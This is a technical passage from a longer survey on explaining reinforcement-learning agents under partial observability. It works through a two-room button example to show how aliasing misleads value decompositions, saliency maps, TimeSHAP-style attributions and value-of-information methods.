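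V₁ = 0.9 × (p V₂ + (1 − p) V₁) and V₂ = (1 − p) + 0.9 p V₁.

Solving for the value of the starting room gives

V₁ = 0.9 p(1 − p) / (0.1 + 0.9p − 0.81p²).

This is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1 and peaks at p ≈ 0.42, where the agent earns about 0.654. An agent that flips a fair coin earns 0.647, so the exact mix matters little near the peak. An agent that remembers one bit earns 0.9.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves that a random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than every deterministic one and still arbitrarily worse than a policy that sees the state. In its example, two states look the same to the agent. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. The rewarded action is different in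 the two states. Take R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that sees the state receives 1 at every step, for a total of 10. A deterministic memoryless agent at best receives 1 and then loses 1 at every later step, for a total of −8. An agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin has an expected total of 0. The differences between these totals grow in proportion to R, so they can be made as large as one likes.

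An agent that alternates the two actions does almost as well as one that sees the state. At worst, it starts with the wrong action, loses 1 on the first step and gains 1 on every later step, for a total of 8. But to alternate, the agent must know whether the step is odd or even, which is a kind of memory. In the fixed-start two-room example, the plan "a on odd steps, b on even steps" earns the full 0.9.

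*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example of how much an agent can gain from knowing the step number. The agent moves along an endless row of squares. In each square, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of −1 and sends it back to the start. The square's colour does not determine which action is which. The best possible return is 10. The best deterministic memoryless policy achieves about 4.02, a policy that cycles through three rules achieves 7.48, and one that cycles through nine achieves 9.61. An explainer should therefore check whether a supposedly memoryless agent receives the step number, because such an agent may be following a fixed plan when it takes different actions at the same observation.

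The worst cases of Singh and colleagues show that randomness can matter, but they give little evidence of how often it does in practice. Other evidence is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods* (2016) cites several earlier studies in which random memoryless policies came close to the optimum. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, doubt that random policies are generally better than deterministic ones. They point to experiments by Cohen and Parmentier, whose deterministic memoryless policies came within 20% of the POMDP optimum on 60% of a large set of problems. They also prefer deterministic policies where predictability and safety matter.

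*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that a memoryless agent never needs to randomise at an observation that only one state can produce. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that the amount of aliasing limits how much randomness is needed, whatever the rewards are.

If an agent randomises at some observation, the explainer has a reason to look for several states behind it. This is only a hint, because the randomness may be left over from training, or two actions may be equally good. The explainer also cannot assume that the agent has found the best mix of actions. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites Littman's result that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method stays fast on large problems.

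### A success rate that depends on the agent's habits

For an agent that starts in room 1 and chooses its actions by flipping a coin, b reaches the goal one time in three. As the effective MDP showed, this frequency depends on the agent's policy, and the exact relation is easy to derive.

The agent enters room 2 only by pressing a in room 1, and every such press succeeds. If it makes N visits to room 1 per run on average, it makes pN visits to room 2. The share of "room" moments that it spends in room 2 is therefore

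pN / (N + pN) = p / (1 + p).

For p = 0.5 this share is 1/3. The agent presses b with the same probability in both rooms, so b succeeds 1/3 of the time. The success rate also depends on where the agent starts. In the random-start version, the same agent spends 40% of its "room" moments in room 2, so b succeeds 40% of the time, although the buttons work the same way.

Values inherit the same dependence. Singh and colleagues define the value of an observation X under a policy π as

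V(X) = Σ P(s | X) V(s),

where the sum runs over the states s and P(s | X) is the long-run probability that the state is s when the agent observes X. The policy affects both factors. It changes the value of each state, as it would in any MDP, and it also changes the weights. Van Zuijlen and Antunes write out how the weights follow from the policy at each step of a run. With full observability, one state has weight 1 and the distribution over states drops out of the choice of action.

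The next table gives the results for four agents in the fixed-start version. The last two columns show the average reward that follows when the agent presses the button at a "room" moment and then continues with its usual mix of actions.

| How often the agent presses a | How often b reaches the goal | Reward per run | Average value of a | Average value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.445 | 0.806 | 0.455 |
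| 42% | 30% | 0.654 | 0.698 | 0.711 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.722 |
| 90% | 47% | 0.319 | 0.306 | 0.625 |

Button a looks far better in the first row, where the agent rarely presses a, and b looks far better in the last row, where the agent rarely presses b. In an MDP, switching to the higher-valued action everywhere could not make an agent do worse. Here, the agent in the first row would switch to always pressing a, the agent in the last row would switch to always pressing b, and both would earn 0.

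This is why van Zuijlen and Antunes improve their policies at one step of the run at a time, recomputing the values after each change. Each change shifts the distribution of states at later steps, so the old values there are out of date. For the same reason, if someone retrains the agent's behaviour early in a run, a value-based explanation of its later choices may become wrong even though its later behaviour has not changed.

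Because b's success rate depends on the agent's habits, changing how often the agent presses each button also provides a test for aliasing. With full observability, the immediate result of b depends only on the state, so its success rate at a given observation should stay the same, apart from sampling noise. A change from 9% to 47% indicates aliasing. The test requires new runs with altered behaviour but not access to the hidden state.

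### Randomness is not indifference

People who see an agent sometimes choose a and sometimes choose b may naturally conclude that the choice matters little. The average values for the agent at the best mix, 0.698 and 0.711, seem to confirm this. If later visits count less, as in the calculation of the lambda discrepancy, the two averages are exactly equal, at 0.702.

Within each room, however, the choice matters a great deal. In room 1, pressing a is worth 0.744 and pressing b 0.589. In room 2, a is worth 0.589 and b is worth 1. The averages tie because the advantage of a in room 1 cancels that of b in room 2. They must tie at the best mix, since otherwise the agent could gain by pressing the better button slightly more often. Because of the tie, a small change in the mix loses almost nothing, while always pressing the same button loses everything.

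The probabilities are not degrees of confidence either. At the best mix the agent presses b 58% of the time, but b works on only 30% of those presses, and the agent is in room 2 for only 30% of its "room" moments. So 58% is not an estimate of where the agent is or of how likely b is to work. The failed presses are not tests, because although a failed b would reveal the room, this agent cannot carry the result to its next step.

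A more accurate explanation is that the agent needs to press a in one room and b in the other but cannot tell the rooms apart, so it chooses between a and b at random to ensure that it eventually presses the right one in each. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes this as using randomisation to simulate memory to a certain extent.

An explainer who calls a memoryless policy optimal should name the measure and the starting conditions. In an MDP, one policy is best from every state at once. Singh and colleagues show that hidden states can make this impossible, as they do in the two rooms. Always pressing b gives room 2 its highest possible value, 1, but gives room 1 a value of 0. The mix that is best for room 1 lowers room 2's value to about 0.827. Singh and colleagues suggest judging a policy by its average reward per step, which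 gives a single number to maximise.

### What the agent's own estimates describe

The averages so far come from counting what actually happens. A trained agent usually has its own estimates, which can be further from the truth. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q of the discounted reward for each action. After each step it moves the estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Like TD, Q-learning assumes the Markov property.

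Singh and colleagues worked out where Q-learning ends up when it is fed observations. Suppose it learns from runs of the coin-flipping agent, which reach the goal with a third of their b presses. If M is the estimate for b, and b looks like the better button, then

M = 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9 × M,

so M ≈ 0.833. The estimate for a is 0.9 × 0.833 = 0.75. The learner therefore settles on always pressing b and predicts a reward of 0.833. From room 1 it will receive 0.

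The prediction is wrong because the formula gives b another one-in-three chance of working after it fails, when a failure actually means that the agent is in room 1, where b will fail again. The learned value of b also depends on how often a was pressed in the training runs. If a was pressed with probability p, the learned value is p/(0.1 + p), which is 0.5 for p = 0.1 and 0.9 for p = 0.9.

With full observability, Q-learning converges to the same values whatever behaviour produced its data, as long as that behaviour keeps trying every action in every state. Sinha and colleagues prove that this does not hold in general for agents that act on an incomplete summary of their history, including stacked frames and recurrent memory states. Two agents with the same design, in the same environment, can therefore learn different values because they explored differently. Explaining why an agent values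 b at 0.833 thus requires describing its training as well as its situation.

### Explanations built on values

Several methods break a value into components according to the type of reward, when the reward arrives, or the situations the agent will pass through.

#### Splitting by type of reward

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) train an agent that keeps a separate Q-function for each type of reward, such as the penalties for crashing and for using fuel. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, they subtract the second action's values from the first's and show the difference for each type. When there are many types, they give only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages.

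In a simulated moon landing, this split showed that auxiliary rewards, which designers add to guide learning, governed nearly all the agent's choices, while the rewards for landing safely had hardly any influence. In another case, it exposed a training error, because the estimated total for a pure penalty, which cannot be above zero, was positive.

They also show that the parts can mislead even when the agent sees the state. One earlier algorithm learns each part as if the agent would pursue that type of reward alone from then on. In a grid with gold, treasure and cliffs, its agent stood under the treasure and walked into a wall, because its value for gold was learned as if the agent would fetch the gold later. Their algorithm updates every part using the action that the whole agent would take. They prove that in an MDP with a table of values, the parts converge to the correct values for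 the optimal policy.

With aliasing, correct averages are not enough. Suppose each failed press of b reduces the coin-flipping agent's reward by 0.1. The next table shows how much better (+) or worse (−) pressing b is than pressing a, first for each room and then averaged over all "room" moments.

| Where the agent is | Difference in goal reward | Difference in penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | −0.129 | −0.171 |
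| Room 2 | +0.417 | +0.129 |
| "Room" (average) | +0.053 | −0.071 |

In room 1, a is better both for reaching the goal and for avoiding penalties, and in room 2, b is better for both. Averaged over the two rooms, b improves the agent's prospects of reaching the goal but brings more penalties, and a is better overall by 0.018. An explainer would therefore report that the agent gives up some of its chance at the goal to avoid penalties, although neither room has this trade-off.

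*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the same kind of splitting to actor-critic algorithms, in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates values. The paper uses the splitting to find out why learning fails.

#### Splitting by time

A value also doesn't show when the reward will come. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can collect a few coins along one path or a single treasure at the end of another. The values of the two paths are 3.52 and 3.26, and these numbers don't show whether a path leads to many early rewards or one late one. The paper's method makes the agent output a list instead of a single value, with the expected reward at each of the next steps and a final entry for everything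 after that.

In Atari games, where they clip every reward to between −1 and 1, they read an expected reward as the agent's probability of getting it, and so as its confidence. In Space Invaders, the plot has sharp peaks 6 and 15 steps ahead and more blurred ones later, which they interpret as the agent being less confident about rewards further in the future. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea to any outcome that a user cares about, such as the chance of a particular event at each future step. Its definitions assume that the agent observes the state.

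Both methods learn the prediction for a later step from the prediction at the next input, which reintroduces the error in Q-learning. For example, when the coin-flipping agent presses b in the fixed-start version, the learned chances of reaching the goal on this press, the next and the one after are 1/3, 1/9 and about 0.09. In recorded runs, the chances are 1/3, 0 and 1/6. The agent cannot reach the goal on the press after a failed b, because it must then be in room 1, at least two presses from the goal.

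The explainer can avoid this error by recording complete runs and averaging what followed. The 1/3 remains in that average, and it reflects the agent's habits rather than its confidence in anything. If a simulator allows the runs to be split by room, the chances are 1, 0 and 0 from room 2 and 0, 0 and 1/4 from room 1. A blur in such a plot can therefore come from real randomness, from distance, or from averaging two sharp but different futures that share one observation.

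#### Splitting by future situation

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) explains an action by the outcome the agent intends. Alongside the values, the agent learns a map of how often it expects to visit each state and take each action there, with later visits discounted. The paper calls this a belief map, though it holds expected future visits, not a belief about the current state.

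They argue that such an explanation cannot in general be recovered after training. Their proof uses a small MDP in which the agent first goes up or down and can then collect a reward of 2 on either side. Both routes are optimal and give the start a value of 2, so nobody can infer from that value which route the agent expects to take. Towers and colleagues make a similar point about their own list, which adds up to the ordinary value but cannot be recovered from it.

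The result concerns only what can be worked out from values, and its example depends on two policies being equally good. An explainer can still run the trained agent many times and record where it goes, but those runs show the agent's behaviour, which can differ from what the agent learned to expect. Towers and colleagues retrain existing agents to produce the list, with scores close to those of the originals. This is a practical way round the problem, but it explains the retrained copy rather than the original agent.

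Yau and colleagues check their maps by multiplying the expected visits by the rewards. If the agent learns with tables, and the map and the values both start from zero, this gives exactly the learned values. They note that this guarantee does not hold for deep networks. The check cannot detect aliasing, however. For the Q-learner that settled on always pressing b, the learned map contains 2.5 discounted presses of b in "room". Multiplied by the average reward of a press, 1/3, this gives 0.833, which matches the learned value. Yet when this agent starts in room 1, it presses b forever, which comes to 10 discounted presses and no reward. The check misses this error because the map and the values both contain it.

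Their experiments show traces of the problem. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they sorted the continuous state into 162 bins, so the agent could not distinguish states in the same bin. Each forward simulation of the agent gave one trajectory, but the learned map spread over many, which they attribute to this coarse view of a chaotic system. Although the map fairly represented what the agent could predict, it was a poor guide to what would happen.

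In their blackjack example, by contrast, averaging over hidden states causes no problem. The reward depends on the dealer's hand, which the player cannot fully see. But the supply of cards is infinite, so the cards already played carry no information about the dealer's next ones. The agent's habits cannot change the odds of each hidden hand, and an agent with perfect memory would face the same odds. Here "a 40% chance of winning" would be a genuine probability given everything the agent could know. In the two rooms, a third is only a frequency, because an agent that remembered its presses would know which room it was in.

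### What the agent would have done, and what would have happened

People often explain a decision by saying what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the building also has a hall, which looks different from the rooms, and the agent is standing in it. The claim "if it had seen 'room', it would have pressed b 58% of the time" is exactly true of the memoryless agent at the best mix, because only its current observation affects its choice.

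If the explanation adds "and it would have expected a reward of 0.71", that number is an average over the agent's usual visits and does not describe a single state. The reward would be 0.654 in room 1 and 0.827 in room 2. The result also depends on how the explainer makes the change. Feeding the network the image of a room while leaving the agent in the hall changes what the agent does, but the action has the same effect it always has in the hall. To move the agent into a room, the explainer must choose which room.

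An explanation of a memoryless agent can state without qualification how the agent's action depends on its current observation. Claims about the action's consequences need a qualification whenever several states share that observation and their probabilities depend on the agent's behaviour.

*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) argues that a truthful explanation has to take into account the limits of what the decision-maker can know and compute. For the agent that uses the best mix of buttons, this rules out "it pressed b because it thought it was in room 2", since the agent has no estimate of which room it is in. It also rules out "it pressed b because b was the best action here", since b was the best action in one room and useless in the other. A truthful explanation could be: "When it observes 'room', this agent presses a 42% of the time and b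 58% of the time. It cannot tell the two rooms apart, and mixing the buttons eventually gets it out, which neither button would do alone."

Any number about consequences should come with the conditions that produced it. Here the warning might be, "In runs that start in room 1, b reached the goal on 30% of presses. It never worked in room 1 and always worked in room 2. The figure will change if the agent's habits or starting room change, even if the building stays the same." If the explainer cannot tell the rooms apart, it must replace the second sentence with a warning that the 30% may cover situations in which b always works and others in which it never does.

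The warning matters because people find these explanations helpful. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) ran two surveys on Atari agents. In both, users preferred explanations about the future to the alternatives. In the survey that asked them to identify an agent's goal, these explanations also led to significantly more correct answers. This is good evidence that people can use such explanations, but the surveys did not test whether people notice when a clear-looking forecast is an average over situations that the agent cannot tell apart.

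## Attributing an action to what the agent saw, remembered or did not know

In the fixed-start version of the two-room example, an agent with one bit of memory needs no random mix and presses a, then b. It observes "room" both times, so its current observation cannot explain why it changed buttons. Attribution methods explain an output by dividing credit for it among the things that influenced it, usually the parts of the current input. When an agent does not see the whole state, earlier steps and facts it lacked are also candidates for credit.

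### Saliency maps of the latest frame

A saliency map is a picture of which parts of an input most affect the agent's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the policy changed. For a patch centred on a chosen pixel, the altered frame Φ and the saliency S are

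Φ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M and S = ½ ‖u(H) − u(H′)‖².

I is the latest frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a grid of weights that are largest at the chosen pixel and fade out around it. ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. u gives the network's scores for the actions before the network converts them into probabilities. H is the sequence of all frames so far, and H′ is the same sequence with Φ in place of the latest frame. Computing S at every fifth pixel in each direction produces the map. Using the agent's value estimate instead of its action scores produces a second map, for value.

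The agents in this work are recurrent. They receive one frame per step and carry a memory state. Because H′ leaves every earlier frame unchanged, the agent enters the current step with the same memory state in both runs. The map therefore measures only what the latest frame adds to that memory.

An empty area of the map therefore does not show that the agent made no use of what was there. In Pong, as the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent needs little information from each frame. But the agent may also have remembered the ball's course from a few frames earlier. Blurring the ball in the latest frame cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

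Greydanus and colleagues acknowledged that memory matters and ran a preliminary test, in which they shrank the agent's memory vector by 1% and measured the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, but they warned that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The pattern in Space Invaders was unclear. The test also gives one number for the whole memory, so it does not identify which earlier event matters.

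The maps work better when the relevant information is in the current frame. In another experiment, the researchers trained agents to imitate an expert and marked the expert's most likely action in a few pixels at the top of the screen. Control agents saw random marks there instead. The two kinds of agent played similarly, but the maps showed that only the first kind relied on the marks. Among 31 students, the share who picked the control agent as the more robust one rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps.

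#### The same map for two different actions

A very small network for the two rooms shows what goes wrong. Let x be 1 when the picture of the room is clear and 0 when it is blurred away. Let the memory m be −1 at the start and +1 after the first press of button a. The network scores a as −mx and b as mx, and the agent presses the button with the higher score.

| Step | Memory m | Scores for a and b | Action | Scores with the picture blurred | Saliency of the picture |
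|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 and −1 | a | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 and 1 | b | 0 and 0 | 1 |

The picture has the same saliency at both steps, although the agent takes opposite actions. If the explainer flips the memory and leaves the picture unchanged, the scores swap and the same formula gives 4 at each step. A different agent could ignore the picture and use −m and m as its scores. It would press the same buttons, and its saliency map would be blank at both steps. That map would be accurate, but it would not explain the switch from a to b.

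### Testing saliency claims by changing the game

Even for agents without memory, people draw stronger conclusions from saliency maps than the maps support. Atrey, Clary and Jensen's *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examined 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained what the agent had learned. Only 3 came with additional experimental evidence. Some claims could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

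Atrey and colleagues propose writing each claim based on a saliency map in a form that an experiment can contradict: a certain object is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then change the state of the game, let the game draw the new screen, and check whether saliency and behaviour follow the claim. Blurring pixels is a weaker test because it can produce images that the game would never draw. They used reimplementations of two Atari games whose variables an experimenter can set, and repeated each test with three kinds of saliency map.

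In Breakout, a player breaks through a wall of bricks with a ball, and strong agents often open a tunnel at one side. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, but this is poor evidence that the agent has a general idea of a tunnel, because the highlighting depends on where the tunnel is. Observers have concluded from the maps that agents aim at the tunnel. If so, the saliency should move with it. Shifting the bricks to one side weakened the saliency on the tunnel, and shifting them to the other side strengthened it. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

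In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. To test this, researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. All four interventions changed the agent's rewards, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same pattern over time as before. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and all but one were statistically insignificant.

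This result also bears on hidden information, because in a deterministic game the score can tell a memoryless agent roughly how far along a fixed route it is, as a step number in its input would. The map highlighted the score but did not show what the agent used it for.

Finally, Atrey and colleagues tested whether enemies in Amidar were more salient when they were close to the player, as they seemed to be. Over 1,000 frames, they found little relationship between distance and saliency. When they intervened to move the enemies, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for generating hypotheses but do not explain behaviour without further tests.

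The researchers studied only feed-forward agents, which have no recurrent memory. They expect much of the approach to carry over to recurrent agents, but not repeated interventions, because a recurrent agent can remember earlier ones.

A single intervention can mislead too. Atrey and colleagues distinguish interventions that change only the pixels, those that change the game state but preserve the concept under study, and those that accidentally change the concept as well. All three change the pixels, but under partial observability an explainer can also change the state without changing any pixel. Suppose the explainer moves the agent from room 2 back to room 1 after its first press of a. The picture and the agent's memory stay the same, so the agent still presses b, which now does nothing.

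The claim "it pressed b because it was in room 2" therefore fails the test, since the agent does the same thing in room 1. It pressed b because its memory stood for room 2. The explainer can test this by changing the history from the start, for instance by forcing the agent's first press to be b. The agent is then in room 1, its memory stands for room 1, and it presses a next.

### Attribution over past steps

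Changing one event in the history can show whether that event mattered. To divide the credit among many events, researchers often use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could be added one at a time. In explanations of neural networks, the players are parts of the input, and researchers leave a part out by replacing it with an uninformative value, such as its average in the training data.

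*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) extends this to recurrent networks. Bento and colleagues considered three ways to handle the memory state. The first, which the saliency maps of Greydanus and colleagues also use, freezes the memory state and changes only the current input, so the current input gets all the credit. The second treats the memory state as one extra feature, so the whole past gets a single number. The third, which *TimeSHAP* uses, changes inputs across the entire sequence and lets the network recompute its memory each time.

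For a sequence of l events, they fit the formula

f(h(z)) ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_l z_l,

where z_j is 1 if event j keeps its real content and 0 if an average event replaces it. The function h builds the altered sequence and f is the network's output. The constant w₀ is the output when every event is average, and w_j is the credit of event j. The credits add up to the difference between the real output and w₀.

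They tested the method on a recurrent network that detects bank fraud in sequences of logins, transactions and changes to account settings. In sequences that the network flagged, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, and earlier events for the other 59%. In one case, the latest transaction received a credit of 0.001, while a change to the account settings four events earlier received 0.48. An explanation based only on the current input would have left out the settings change.

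#### What to count as an event

The fraud detector's input contains only observations, whereas an agent's history also includes its own actions. At the second step of the fixed-start version, the agent's history is "room", a, "room". Suppose its memory is a bit that flips at every a, and let the output be 1 if it presses b next and 0 otherwise. Removing either observation changes nothing, but removing the press of a makes the agent press a again. The press therefore gets the full credit of 1, and an explainer who listed only past observations as events would find no cause.

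A credit of zero can mislead even when the list is complete. Suppose random exploration has made this agent press a twice, so it is back in room 1 and about to press a again. The output is 0 with both presses, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither. Whichever press is added first raises the output by 1, and the other then lowers it by 1. Each press is added first in half of the orders, so both have a Shapley value of 0, even though leaving out either one would change the agent's next action.

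The replacement value is also a problem, because the agent never does the average of "pressed a" and "pressed b", and its response to such an input may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Removing a press also leaves a record that may not match the later observations. In larger environments, an explainer would do better to substitute events that led to the same observations in other recorded runs.

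#### Costs

With l events there are 2ˡ combinations to try. The median sequence in the fraud data had about 139 events, so Bento and colleagues sampled 32,000 combinations, a negligible fraction of the total. The resulting credits had a standard deviation across repeated runs of 1.71 times the mean.

To reduce this variation, they group old events together. The procedure splits the sequence in two, starting from the end, and computes the credit of the older part as a whole, which takes only four combinations. It moves the split further back until the older part's credit falls below a chosen threshold, then treats that part as one event. At the threshold they recommend, the median length fell to 14, the relative variation fell to 0.98, and they could compute exact values for 58.3% of sequences.

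The grouping works because old events rarely matter in the fraud data, but agents are often interesting because an old event does matter. In the T-maze, the older part always contains the colour that determines the correct turn, so its credit never falls below the threshold and the procedure groups nothing, however long the corridor is. With the two presses of a, by contrast, the older press has a credit of 0, so the procedure would set it aside as unimportant.

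The fraud study also explained only one prediction per sequence, whereas an agent chooses an action at every step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024), a study of intensive care patients, extends TimeSHAP to networks with an output at each step and explains each output using all the steps up to that point. Someone explaining a long run would have to repeat the calculation for each action of interest.

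#### Gradients through memory

A cheaper approach is to compute how sensitive the agent's current output is to small changes in each past observation. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, trace these gradients backwards through the memory. For an agent at step n, the share of observation oₜ is

δ(t) = Σ ‖∇ₜ Q(n, a)‖ / Σᵢ Σ ‖∇ᵢ Q(n, a)‖,

where ∇ₜ Q(n, a) lists how much the estimated value of action a at step n responds to each pixel of oₜ. The sums without an index run over the actions, and i runs over all observations up to step n. Averaging the shares over many runs, with time rescaled so that every run has the same length, gives what they call the recall density.

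Wang, He and colleagues built ten games, each with a fully observable and a partially observable version, and trained agents with seven kinds of memory. In the fully observable versions, the latest observation contains everything relevant, so it should receive all the credit. But observations from the first two thirds of a run received a substantial share of the credit for every kind of memory and every game, even though the networks had a connection that let them bypass their memory. The researchers call this problem value smearing.

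In experiments, adding noise to a single past frame, or shuffling the first few observations of a run, could change the later values and the preferred action, so the gradients reflected a real dependence on irrelevant history. A map that highlights an uninformative frame may therefore be a correct description of the agent, and dismissing it would miss a weakness in the agent. But the map does not show that the frame contained something the task required.

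In a partially observable game, there is usually no agreed answer to how much credit each past step deserves. Wang, He and colleagues found similar patterns in the partially observable versions but note that they could not easily measure the error in the credit. The two-room example is small enough that the correct credit can be worked out. It also shows a gap in the recall density, which covers only observations and so has no entry for the press of a that explains the press of b.

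### Revealing what the agent did not know

At the first step of the random-start version, the agent has no history to credit for its action. It presses b because it does not know which room it is in, so explaining the action requires asking what it would do if it knew. *Explaining the Behavior of POMDP-based Agents Through the Impact of Counterfactual Information* (Mahmud, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024) turns this question into a procedure called Sequential Information Probing. The procedure requires an explicit POMDP whose states consist of features, such as the colour of a traffic light and the position of another car.

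1. The explainer chooses a set F of features and builds a "mirror world", which is identical to the original except that the agent observes those features perfectly.
2. The explainer measures some quantity, such as the agent's expected reward, for an agent that stays in the original world.
3. The explainer measures it again for an agent that spends some steps in the mirror world and then returns to the original. The difference is the effect of the information.
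4. The explainer repeats the comparison for every set of features and uses the Shapley value to divide the total effect among them.

The procedure has three variants, which differ in how long the agent has the information and whether it adapts its policy. In the fixed-length variant, the agent knows that it will have the information for K steps and adapts its policy. In the geometric variant, the agent also adapts, but at each step it returns to the original world with a fixed probability, so it never knows how long the information will last. In the myopic variant, the agent has the information for K steps but keeps the policy computed for the original world.

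Guaranteeing several steps of perfect information can change what the agent does. In one example, a vehicle at an intersection can take a more efficient route straight across or a less efficient one to the side. Its estimate of the traffic improves while it waits and worsens when it moves. Without perfect information, it waits, lets any cars pass and takes the less efficient route, because having to stop in the middle of the intersection would be risky. With one step of perfect information, it waits for less time but still takes that route. With several guaranteed steps, it sometimes drives straight across. The geometric variant did not lead to this behaviour, even when the information lasted more than six steps on average.

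#### Value of information

The value of information is the expected reward that the agent loses by lacking some information. For a belief β and K steps of information about F, it is

VoI(β, F, K) = E[V_F(β, K) − V(β)].

V is the agent's value in the original world, and V_F is its value when it starts in the mirror world. E averages over the states the agent considers possible, weighted by β, because nobody knows the true state. In the mirror world, the agent's belief also rules out every state that conflicts with the revealed features.

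In the random-start version, the agent's best first press is worth 0.905, against an average of 0.95 if it knew its room. One step of full information is therefore worth

0.95 − 0.905 = 0.045.

More steps add nothing, because the agent can keep track of its room once it knows which room it is in. All three variants give the same answer here as long as the agent spends at least one step in the mirror world.

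The value of information is different from uncertainty. Knowing the room is worth most, about 0.068, when the probability p of starting in room 2 is 0.25, because the choice between a and b is closest there, even though the agent is more uncertain about the room at p = 0.5. Knowing a feature can also be worth nothing when the agent is completely uncertain about it, as with the lamp that lights up in both rooms and does not affect the buttons.

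The calculation uses the agent's own model, so any mistake in that model carries over to the result. For the agent that wrongly assumes the fixed start, the computed value of knowing the room is 0, although half of its runs go wrong. A value of 0 can therefore mean either that the agent has the information it needs or that it is confidently mistaken. The calculation also requires an explicit belief. If the agent doesn't have one, the explainer has to train another network to produce it or try to decode beliefs from the agent's activations.

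#### Splitting the value between features

To see how the Shapley split works, suppose the two buttons have swapped functions in half of the buildings, and the agent knows neither its room nor the wiring. Each of the four combinations of room and wiring has probability 0.25. Each press in the agent's best plan reaches the goal in one more combination, so the agent always gets there within four steps and its expected reward is 0.25 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ 0.860.

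| What the agent learns at the start | Expected reward | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.860 | 0 |
| The room | 0.880 | 0.020 |
| The wiring | 0.905 | 0.045 |
| Both | 0.950 | 0.090 |

The two pieces of information add 0.090 together, but an explainer who revealed each one only on its own would account for just 0.065. The room adds 0.020 if it is revealed first and 0.045 if it is revealed after the wiring, so its share is the average, about 0.033. The wiring adds 0.045 if it is revealed first and 0.070 if it is revealed after the room, so its share is about 0.058. The two shares add up to the total of 0.090.

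#### Influence of information

Value of information concerns what lies ahead. To explain something the agent has already done, Mahmud and colleagues define the influence of information as

IoI = E[Σ log π(aₜ | βₜ) − Σ log π_F(aₜ | β′ₜ)].

The first sum measures how likely the observed actions are under the agent's own policy π and beliefs βₜ. The second measures how likely they are under the informed policy π_F and the beliefs β′ₜ, which include the revealed features. The average is over the hidden states the agent may have passed through. A positive result means the agent would have been less likely to act this way if it had known the revealed features. The unit is bits if the logarithms are base 2.

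The formula has no finite value if the informed agent would never take the observed action, because it then includes the logarithm of zero. Mahmud and colleagues therefore give every action some probability. One option is to give the best action a probability of 1 − ε and divide ε among the others. With ε = 0.1, the uninformed agent in the random-start version presses b first with probability 0.9. An informed agent does so with probability 0.9 in room 2 and 0.1 in room 1.

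If b fails, the explainer knows that the agent was in room 1, and the influence of knowing the room is log₂(0.9/0.1) ≈ 3.2 bits. If b reaches the goal, the agent was in room 2 and the influence is 0. The agent made the same decision with the same belief in both runs, so the explanations differ only because the outcomes did. An explanation of the decision as the agent faced it should average the influence over the agent's belief at the time, which gives about 1.6 bits. The influence also depends on ε, and at ε = 0.01 the 3.2 bits become 6.6.

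### Information-seeking and goal-seeking actions

Mahmud and colleagues use the influence of information to distinguish actions that gather information from actions that pursue the goal. Information-gathering actions should become less likely in the mirror world, because an agent that already has the information has no reason to gather it.

This test is sound in one direction only, because an action can depend on the agent's ignorance without being an attempt to reduce it. For example, an agent at the junction of the T-maze that has forgotten the colour may guess "up". If it knew the colour, it would go down half of the time, so the influence is positive. But the run ends after the turn, so the guess cannot teach the agent anything useful.

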